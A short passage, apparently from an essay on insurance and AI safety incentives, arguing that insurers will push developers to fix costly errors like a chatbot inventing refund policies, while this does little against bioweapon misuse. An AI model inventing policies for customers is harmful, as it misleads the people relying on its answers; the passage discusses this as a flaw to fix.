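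But the overlap is only partial. A developer can stop its chatbot inventing refund policies without making it less useful to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. If most of an insurer's claims come from invented refund policies, the insurer will press the developer to fix those.
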